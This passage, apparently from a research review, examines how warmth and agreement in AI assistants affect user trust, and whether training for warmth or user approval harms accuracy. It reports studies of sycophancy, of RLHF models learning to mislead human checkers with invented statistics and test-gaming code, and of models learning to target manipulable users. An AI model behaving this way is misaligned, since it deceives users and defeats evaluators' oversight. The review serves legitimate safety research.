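Each of the experiments above lasted a single session, which leaves little time for rapport to develop. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) studied 242 people in the Netherlands who received recipe suggestions from a virtual assistant over 15 weekdays. The assistant was friendly, asking how people were and wishing them "a delicious day". On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a lemonade from a lesser-known brand. Participants then rated their trust in the assistant and their attitude to the brand.

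When people's trust in the assistant increased, their attitude to the brand later improved. Ischen and colleagues conclude that people need some interaction with an assistant before it becomes persuasive. Trust rose first, which makes it more plausible that trust led to persuasion, but the researchers didn't assign different levels of trust at random. The assistant also learned more about everyone's preferences over the weeks, so better recipes may have improved both trust and attitudes to the brand. Of the 402 people who completed the recruitment stage, only 246 answered all the later questionnaires, and those who disliked the assistant may have been more likely to drop out.

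One explanation that Ischen and colleagues propose is that people became less critical of the assistant's motives as they came to trust it. People may instead have reasoned that an assistant with good recipes would probably recommend a good drink, which is sensible if it is equally reliable about both. A stronger test would have the assistant give people good advice for several weeks and then recommend something clearly worse than the alternatives. Researchers could then compare how many of these people noticed with how many new users did.

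## Experiments that vary warmth or agreement and measure trust

Few researchers have varied a chatbot's tone while keeping the rest of its answers the same. More have varied how much the chatbot agrees with the user, and agreement seems to affect ratings more than a friendly tone does.

### Changing only the tone

Yazan and colleagues ran one of the cleanest tests of tone. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to install automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended a budget for the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Participants then questioned an assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

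Half of the participants used a warm version of the assistant, with greetings, praise and emojis, and half used a neutral one. Half of each group also got explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies. Participants then rated their emotional trust (how comfortable they felt relying on the assistant) and their competent trust (whether they found it honest and unbiased).

| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection | Emotional trust (1–7) | Competent trust (1–7) |
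|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% | 4.60 | 5.09 |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% | 4.44 | 4.80 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% | 4.47 | 4.79 |

The switching rates include only people who had first approved the budget. Neither these rates nor trust differed significantly between the four assistants.

Warmth made the assistant less persuasive only when the explanations weren't tailored. It had no significant effect when averaged over the tailored and untailored versions. The finding that praise and emojis reduce persuasion therefore rests on a comparison between two groups of about 100 people, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have signalled an intent to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test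 either idea. The budget question had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the people who resisted the assistant judged better than those who followed it.

Warmth barely changed the trust ratings. Its estimated effect was +0.03 points on emotional trust and −0.07 on competent trust, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. These results make it unlikely that warmth raised trust as much as in the invented example used for the formal argument, where a warm tone added 0.3 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 0.45 on a seven-point scale. However, participants already found the neutral assistants fairly warm (4.5 out of 7, against 5.4 for the warm ones), so the experiment tested the effect of adding warmth to a polite assistant, and a curt one might have lost more trust.

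The two kinds of trust were also linked to opposite reactions. When the other kind of trust was equal, people with higher competent trust moved further from the experts, and people with higher emotional trust moved less. A survey that combined both into one trust score could hide this difference.

A larger experiment also found that an AI's manner had little effect on trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with an AI instructed to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants rated the extroverted version as warmer (3.42 against 3.03 out of 5) but trusted the two versions about equally (3.42 against 3.37), and both shifted opinions by the same amount. Extroversion isn't quite the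 same as warmth, since an outgoing AI also does more to keep a conversation going.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for users' judgments about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine having written one of four Reddit posts and to read an AI's answer to it. Readers of the forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The AI's answer either sided with the participant or told them they were in the wrong, in the tone of either a machine or a close friend. The friendly tone, which included phrases such as "I'm here for you", made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

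### When praise comes with agreement

Tone did affect one rating in that experiment, moral trust, which combined judgments of whether the AI was truthful, genuine and well-meaning on a scale from 0 to 7. Based on the reported regression, a friendly tone raised moral trust by about 0.4 points when the AI criticized the user and lowered it by about 0.2 when the AI took the user's side. Siding with the user raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the AI's tone was machine-like but hardly at all when it was friendly. These estimates assume that the regression coded each condition as 0 or 1, which fits the reported averages.

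Sun and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans chat about self-driving cars with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. The two consistent versions then kept giving both sides, while the two adaptive versions gave only arguments that supported the participant's view. One version of each kind paid compliments, and the other kept to a neutral, professional style.

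| Average perceived authenticity (1–7) | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The authenticity score was higher when participants disagreed that the chatbot seemed artificial or insincere, or was "pretending something just to please its users". When the chatbot adopted the user's view, participants found the complimentary version less authentic and the neutral version more authentic. Drawing on research into persuasion knowledge, Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal at face value but suspect a strategy when two come together.

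The evidence that this pattern extends to trust is indirect. Sun and Wang estimated that adaptation affected trust through perceived authenticity, and that compliments changed this effect. But participants rated authenticity and trust in the same survey, so trust may have shaped their judgments of authenticity rather than the reverse. Compliments also seemed to raise trust separately, by giving people more of a sense of human contact. The difference in tone was slight, with participants rating the complimentary versions 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81.

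Still, the two experiments suggest that an assistant that adopts the user's opinion in a dry, professional tone may gain more trust by doing so than an effusive one would. A developer who screened only for excessive praise and emojis would miss this risk.

### Agreement, trust and willingness to apologise

Eder and colleagues also assigned each AI a position for or against the topic at random, so it agreed with participants by chance, not to flatter them. Participants still rated an AI that shared their opinion as more trustworthy and competent, and were more satisfied with it. Sharing a personality with the AI was linked to slightly lower trust, but this link was only about a third as strong as the one between shared opinion and trust.

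Participants also thought the AI was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their answers before and after the discussion shifted more when it disagreed. This difference is partly expected, since people who already agree with the AI have less reason to change their answers. People who give an extreme answer once also tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like being persuaded by an AI that disagreed. Still, a survey question about how persuasive the chatbot was would have ranked the versions in the wrong order.

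Cheng and colleagues tested how an AI's agreement affects people's judgment of their own conduct. In a second experiment, 800 people described a real past conflict, such as having excluded someone, and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other as unjustified. The table gives the difference between the agreeing version and the critical one, as a percentage of the critical version's average.

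| Effect of an agreeing AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The measure of willingness to repair the relationship combined how strongly participants agreed that they should apologise, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves. These are intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. In written comments, participants called the agreeing AI "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. Someone who had received one-sided support could therefore believe it was impartial, and a developer would not be able to tell from their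 trust rating.

The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers told participants in one experiment that an answer came from either a human or an AI, and knowing that it came from an AI didn't protect them from its influence. Similarly, an AI label didn't reduce political persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

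The live experiment compared trust in two biased advisers, so it doesn't show how an honest one would have scored. Participants brought conflicts in which both sides may have had a point, but the critical AI had to treat the participants' behaviour as morally unacceptable, which gave them good reason to trust it less. The experiment with imagined conflicts is better in this respect because Reddit's readers had agreed that the writer was at fault.

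Some of the same researchers later compared an affirming AI with a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instructed one AI to affirm the user's views and another to present several perspectives without taking sides. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, the affirming AI didn't make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the difference they found came from their comparison AI's criticism of users.

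### Choosing to feel understood

In one of the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 Americans described a personal situation and had three short conversations about it, each with a different unlabelled AI. One AI affirmed their views, one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected by chance.

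People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it had given the most objective advice. So people could tell the AIs apart to some extent, and many cared more about feeling understood than about objectivity.

The same distinction appeared when people rated a single AI. In another experiment, with 391 participants, the affirming AI scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing people's strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. This gives some hope that developers could improve trust ratings by asking how useful the information was, since asking only whether people liked the conversation would reward affirmation. But the affirming AI also scored higher when participants rated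 how helpful the whole conversation had been.

A three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans compared an affirming AI, a neutral AI and no AI. Participants in the two AI groups had 12 conversations on topics chosen because affirmation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, people with the affirming AI felt more understood, rated it as more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. An analysis found that the affirming AI's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of other people.

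Participants also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, even though the AI didn't remember earlier conversations, so rapport may not require memory. People with the affirming AI reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, but ratings collected after each conversation would have suggested the opposite.

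### More accurate and less trusted

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions and three versions instructed to be more or less agreeable. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version had to look for reasons to support the user and disagree only gently. The hard-sycophantic version had to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

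| Version | Correct on general knowledge questions | Correct after repeated pressure from a mistaken user | Told both sides of a conflict that they weren't at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The instructions hardly changed the model's accuracy on neutral questions, as the first column of figures shows, but they did change whether it kept a correct answer when a user pushed back. A test made up only of neutral questions would have missed this difference between the four versions.

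Two hundred people then each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective version averaged 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. People also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the other three. Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the baseline, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

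The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The raters discussed policy questions with no agreed answer, so none of them saw the hard-sycophantic version abandon a correct one. The results therefore show that instructions that make a model more reliable under pressure can also lower its ratings in an ordinary discussion, but not that people knowingly prefer a less accurate assistant.

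Accuracy under pressure fell by 51 percentage points from the baseline to the hard-sycophantic version, without a detectable change in approval. Selecting models by these ratings would therefore be unlikely to make them more sycophantic than the baseline, but it wouldn't reveal the loss of accuracy if something else did. The ratings would also discourage a developer from making the baseline more objective.

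Users' opinions and work changed less than their ratings did. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The writing task was probably too easy for honest criticism to make much difference.

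Agreeable assistants fare worse when the work is harder. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2026) had novices debug machine-learning programs with a language model's help. A highly sycophantic assistant could reinforce the novices' misconceptions and lead them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly. Most users said they hadn't noticed the signs of sycophancy.

Participants in Sun and Wang's experiment seem to have been more alert, at least when compliments came with agreement. One likely reason is that they could see the chatbot give both sides of the argument in its first message and then drop one. But a novice who misunderstands a program can't easily see that the assistant has endorsed a mistake, because recognizing the mistake takes knowledge the novice lacks.

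### How the studies compare

| Study | What the researchers varied | What users rated or chose | Judgment, behaviour or accuracy measured | Did the two diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Greetings, praise and emojis; tailored explanations | Trust | Confidence in experts; budget decision | Partly: warmth alone changed confidence, but not trust or decisions |
| Eder and colleagues | Extroverted or introverted manner; assigned opinion | Trust, warmth, persuasiveness | Change of opinion | Yes: agreeing AIs rated higher, disagreeing ones changed opinions more |
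| Sun and Wang | Compliments; adopting the user's view | Authenticity, trust | Attitude to self-driving cars | Unclear: attitudes did not shift overall |
| Cheng and colleagues | Siding with or against the user; friendly wording in one experiment | Trust, quality | Belief in being right; willingness to repair | Yes: higher trust, less willingness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging responses | Feeling understood, helpfulness, preferred AI | Satisfaction with social life over three weeks | Yes: better ratings, slightly lower satisfaction |
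| Naveed and Fain | Instructions to be objective or sycophantic | Trust, respect, satisfaction | Model's accuracy under pressure; opinions; emails | Yes for accuracy, no for email quality |
| Bo and colleagues | Degree of sycophancy | Whether they noticed it | Success at debugging | Yes: worse work, mostly unnoticed |

Many of the results in the fourth column are also survey answers, such as how willing people said they were to apologise and how satisfied they were with their friends. The main exceptions are the debugging results, the emails and the accuracy tests. Only the debugging study connects a user's poor performance to the assistant that caused it.

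### How tone and agreement get mixed together

Most of these designs change tone and agreement together, as Naveed and Fain say of their own study. An assistant told to point out problems in the user's reasoning will probably sound less warm than one told to validate the user, so its lower ratings could reflect its tone, its disagreement or both.

Even careful experiments can fail to separate warmth from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their AIs identical instructions on tone. But language models tend to be affirming by default, so the researchers had a second model remove validating and affirming language from the neutral AI's answers, which may also have removed some warmth. Sun and Wang varied compliments and opinions separately, but one of the compliments they suggested to the model was "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement. A complimentary chatbot that said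 this and then listed arguments on both sides could seem inconsistent.

In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people rated an AI as warmer when it shared their opinion, even though its instructions on manner didn't depend on its opinion. Users' warmth ratings therefore don't separate warmth from agreement, and statistically adjusting trust ratings for perceived warmth would also remove part of the effect of agreement.

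Developers can subtract the amount that a warm tone adds to trust ratings, but they can't do the same for agreement, because agreeing is the right response when the user is right. A penalty on all agreement would teach a model to contradict people who are correct.

A better experiment would independently vary whether the tone is warm, whether the assistant agrees, and whether the user is right, which makes eight versions. None of the seven studies includes all eight. If people trusted a warm assistant more when it corrected them, as the moral trust ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggest, warmth could make honest disagreement easier to accept. If warmth raised trust only when the assistant endorsed a mistake, the ratings would be misleading in the way the formal argument describes.

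### What the results imply for the four claims

These experiments give little support to the claim that warmth raises trust ratings. In the two that best isolated manner, changing it left trust almost unchanged. Moral trust did rise when a friendly AI criticized the user, and Sun and Wang found an indirect effect on trust through a sense of human contact. Agreement affects ratings more consistently, though Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the effect levels off once an assistant is about as agreeable as current ones.

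None of the studies directly tests whether warmth makes errors and steering harder to notice. Yazan and colleagues gave their assistant a hidden aim but didn't ask participants whether they had detected it. The debugging study shows that users can overlook sycophancy that harms their work, but not that a cooler tone would have helped them notice it. Yazan and colleagues mention that in their earlier work, warmth made people more likely to accept AI answers mainly when they were uncertain. If that holds generally, a fictional budget with nothing at stake was a poor test of the effect.

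Naveed and Fain show that instructing a model to agree and validate makes it less accurate under pressure, but that amounts to requesting sycophancy outright. Training for warmth alone is a fairer test of whether warm models behave worse. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes models whose error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points after such training.

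These experiments didn't involve training a model on the ratings, so they can't show that training strengthens the problem. But their results do meet the condition that Shapira and colleagues identified for light training, which is that agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher average reward than correcting them. People who imagined themselves in conflicts where they were at fault gave higher ratings to an AI that told them they weren't. A reward model trained on those ratings would favour the same answer.

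## Experiments that train models for warmth or approval

A developer can make a model warm directly, by training it on warm answers, or indirectly, by training it to win people's approval. Experiments with warm answers test whether a friendly tone makes a model less accurate even without a reward for pleasing people. Experiments that train for approval test whether models learn to earn good ratings in ways that would trouble the raters.

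### Five models trained on warm answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer while trying to keep the content of their answers the same. Four were open models of different sizes (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b), and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on the rewritten answers. After two passes through the data, the models gave answers that human raters found warmer than the originals'.

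The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and on prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge, and the average rise was 7.4 points. The University of Oxford announced a rise of 10 to 30 points, which also appears in the paper's summary. That range is higher than all of these averages, so it can only describe particular models and conditions.

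Adding a sentence about the user's feelings, or a mistaken belief, to the same questions also changed the gap between the warm models and the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
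| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example from the paper, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model replies that it is sorry to hear this and that the user is right. Sadness was the only emotion that widened the gap significantly, while anger and happiness made little difference.

Some figures differ between the journal version and the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). In the preprint, the researchers compared the 11.9-point gap for sad users with a baseline of 6.8 points and wrote that sadness nearly doubled the gap. In the journal version, they used a baseline of 7.4 points and reported a 60% increase. The rise in errors on disinformation is 5.2 points in the preprint and 5.4 in the journal version.

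### The cold-model control

Any fine-tuning can make a model lose old skills as it learns new ones, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge and a test of school mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

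In the most informative check, the researchers trained three models in the opposite direction, using the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models ended up between 3 points worse and 13 points better than their originals. They made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. The preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues had reported significant differences in around 90% of conditions, but that figure covered two models and did not include GPT-4o.

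This makes it hard to attribute the harm to the conversations themselves, since the cold models learned from the same ones. But a cold rewrite changes more than warmth. An instruction to be direct may also teach a model to state the correct answer plainly, and the warm-cold comparison would then exaggerate the harm from warmth. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in other ways. A control that keeps the original tone would help settle the question.

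### A rival explanation

That control is central to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, which Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published in October 2026. They rebuilt the training set from the same source of shared ChatGPT conversations and enlarged it to 15,870. They then took three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the original answers and another on answers rewritten with the warmth instructions Ibrahim and colleagues used.

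Both versions got worse. The table compares average changes in accuracy on the three tests that are most similar between the two teams. The last two columns show averages over the three models, calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Ibrahim and colleagues, warm answers | Shi and colleagues, original answers | Shi and colleagues, warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −4.9 points | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
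| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −8.4 points | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −8.6 points | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

The models trained on the original answers also had the losses in the last column, which suggests that warmth was not the cause. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the tasks it is later given. The shared conversations are long and wander across topics, whereas the tests are mostly single factual questions. Training on such conversations can make a model worse at answering those questions, whatever the tone of the training answers.

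To test this explanation, the researchers built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, with warm answers written by GPT-4o. Models trained on this set lost at most 3 points on any of the three tests in the table. This fits the mismatch explanation, though some of the new examples came from MedQA's own practice questions, which could have hidden a loss on that test.

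### What remains of the effect

The two experiments are harder to compare than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained on roughly ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so their models had more opportunity to forget earlier training. Their models were also small, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment only the smallest model lost general knowledge. For larger models and lighter training, the cold control remains good evidence that training on the conversations alone does little damage.

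Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the questions about misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words. A model has little chance to soften a correction when it only picks an option. The warm models in the earlier experiment also performed well on multiple-choice questions, so this format could miss an effect that appears in conversation.

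Shi and colleagues also didn't repeat the condition that produced the largest gap, a user who is both emotional and mistaken. Their test of sycophancy asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. Before fine-tuning, the three models already chose the user's opinion at least 93% of the time, so the test could show an increase in sycophancy of at most seven percentage points.

The evidence on emotion alone counts against the earlier result. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. On the three shared tests, the remarks lowered the warm models' scores by about 2 points on average and the untrained models' scores by about 1, so warmth training barely increased sensitivity to emotion. But this average covers all four emotions, and Ibrahim and colleagues found a larger gap only for sadness.

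Other results in the study by Shi and colleagues show that warmth can lower accuracy for reasons other than distribution shift. When the researchers instructed Llama to be warm, without training it, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on misconceptions and from 55% to 43% on medicine. An instruction doesn't change what the model has learned, so forgetting can't be the cause. When they told it to keep its warmth for emotional topics, accuracy on both tests was higher than without any warmth. The effect also depends on the model and the task. The same instruction to be warm hardly affected the medical score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt helped it organise its reasoning.

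Results for honesty under pressure were more consistent. The MASK test pushes a model to assert something false, for instance by requesting an article that claims the moon landing was a hoax, and checks its answer against what it otherwise treats as true. Training on the smaller set with uniformly warm answers reduced honesty from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues also trained versions to vary their tone: direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional on medicine and warm for emotional support. With both the smaller and larger training sets, these versions were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in all three models. Some of this advantage may come from the firm examples, which teach a model to correct people as well as how to sound.

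Together, the two studies support the claim that training a model to be warm in every answer can make it less likely to contradict people. They don't support the broader claim that warmth necessarily makes models less accurate. The size of the effect in a commercial assistant, whose developers also train it for accuracy, is still unknown.

Current models seem to have trouble separating kindness from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy and for the opposite failure, withholding validation that a user deserves. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but seldom withheld deserved validation. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then withheld deserved validation significantly more often, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four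 assistants, even an accuracy instruction that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two. Developers who try to remove sycophancy with a prompt may therefore also remove harmless kindness.

### What people's choices reward

The experiments on warm answers did not use human ratings in training, but RLHF does. To find out what kinds of answers people rate highly, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers had chosen between the two answers in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices.

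No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most influential features, but truthful answers also had an advantage. The crowdworkers' choices therefore gave models a modest incentive to agree, as well as an incentive to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the incentive to agree depends on the subject, whether the user is right, how open the user is and how the annotators worked.

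A reward model can amplify a small human preference. Sharma and colleagues tested the one Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the model's scores for answers that persuasively agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. It scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high reward score.

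Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken belief, so they had no reason to enjoy hearing it confirmed, but they couldn't look anything up. Independent raters aren't swayed by the pleasure of being agreed with, but they still have difficulty judging subjects they don't know.

Training on these rewards had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated mistakes more often, and its feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user said they liked it. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so its earlier training must have contributed. Shapira and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect mixed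 effects, since the outcome depends on which answers the original model produces as well as on the average reward.

These results come from early assistants. Claude 1.3, one of the five that Sharma and colleagues tested, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user said they didn't think its answer was right and asked whether it was sure. The newer models in *FIGS* are still often sycophantic by default, but they respond to an instruction to be accurate, which suggests that developers have more control over sycophancy than they did in 2023.

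### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training made models' wrong answers harder to recognise. This change is less visible than increased agreement, which an attentive rater might learn to watch for. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. The researchers trained each with reinforcement learning and had people judge its answers before and after.

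For the reading questions, the researchers used two rewards, one from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward after seeing that their human checkers relied on a few simple tests of their own.

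The checkers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were checking.

| Reward used in training | Change in share of answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
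| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its errors can't explain the result. Checkers didn't put in less effort either. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

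The formal argument treated p, the chance that a user notices bad behaviour, as fixed during training. Here, training with rewards from Chatbot Arena reduced the equivalent figure, the chance of catching a wrong answer, from 53% to 30%. A developer who found p to be high before training could therefore be wrong about the finished model.

The reading model learned to invent statistics, quote passages selectively and keep its argument consistent, where the earlier version might start by defending one option and end up defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the checkers' own tests. One such program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed a checker's first test. Friendliness played no evident part in either model's behavior.

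When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small even for 2024, with 7 billion parameters, and the time limits left people little chance to check everything. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

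### Models that target the users who reward manipulation

The checkers in that experiment all wanted accurate answers, but some of an assistant's users may reward behaviour that harms them, for example by thanking the assistant for encouraging a bad decision. Williams and Carroll (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on feedback from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception when these earned positive feedback.

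Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models also learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

The earlier invented example, in which steering raised a rating by 0.5 points when the user missed it and lowered it by 2 when the user noticed, shows why such targeting raises ratings. If 98% of users always notice and 2% never do, a model that steers everyone loses 1.95 points on average, so training would quickly discourage it. A model that steers only the 2% gains 0.5 points with each of them and loses nothing elsewhere. The 20% threshold no longer protects anyone, because it applies to p among the users the model chooses to steer, and none of them notice.

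The overall average rating would rise by 0.01 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a developer would need more than 150,000 ratings for each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference, which would look like a slight improvement. Testers would see the assistant's good behaviour unless they resembled the vulnerable users.

This evidence is limited because researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Real people may be less consistent, and a model may find it harder to tell which of them are vulnerable. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to identify and exploit such users if they exist and reveal their vulnerability, but it doesn't show how many real users are like this.

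### Training on real users' reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model using the heart reactions that people gave to answers from its chatbot, Meta AI. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

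The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, and two were also rewarded for predicted hearts, one with a moderate weight and the other with a high weight. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users, who received one of the three at random.

| Result | No reward for hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
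| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while answers stayed almost the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This is good evidence that training on a form of approval from real users can make a model warmer, even though nobody asked for warmth. The training did this through emotional conversations, where Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more mistakes.

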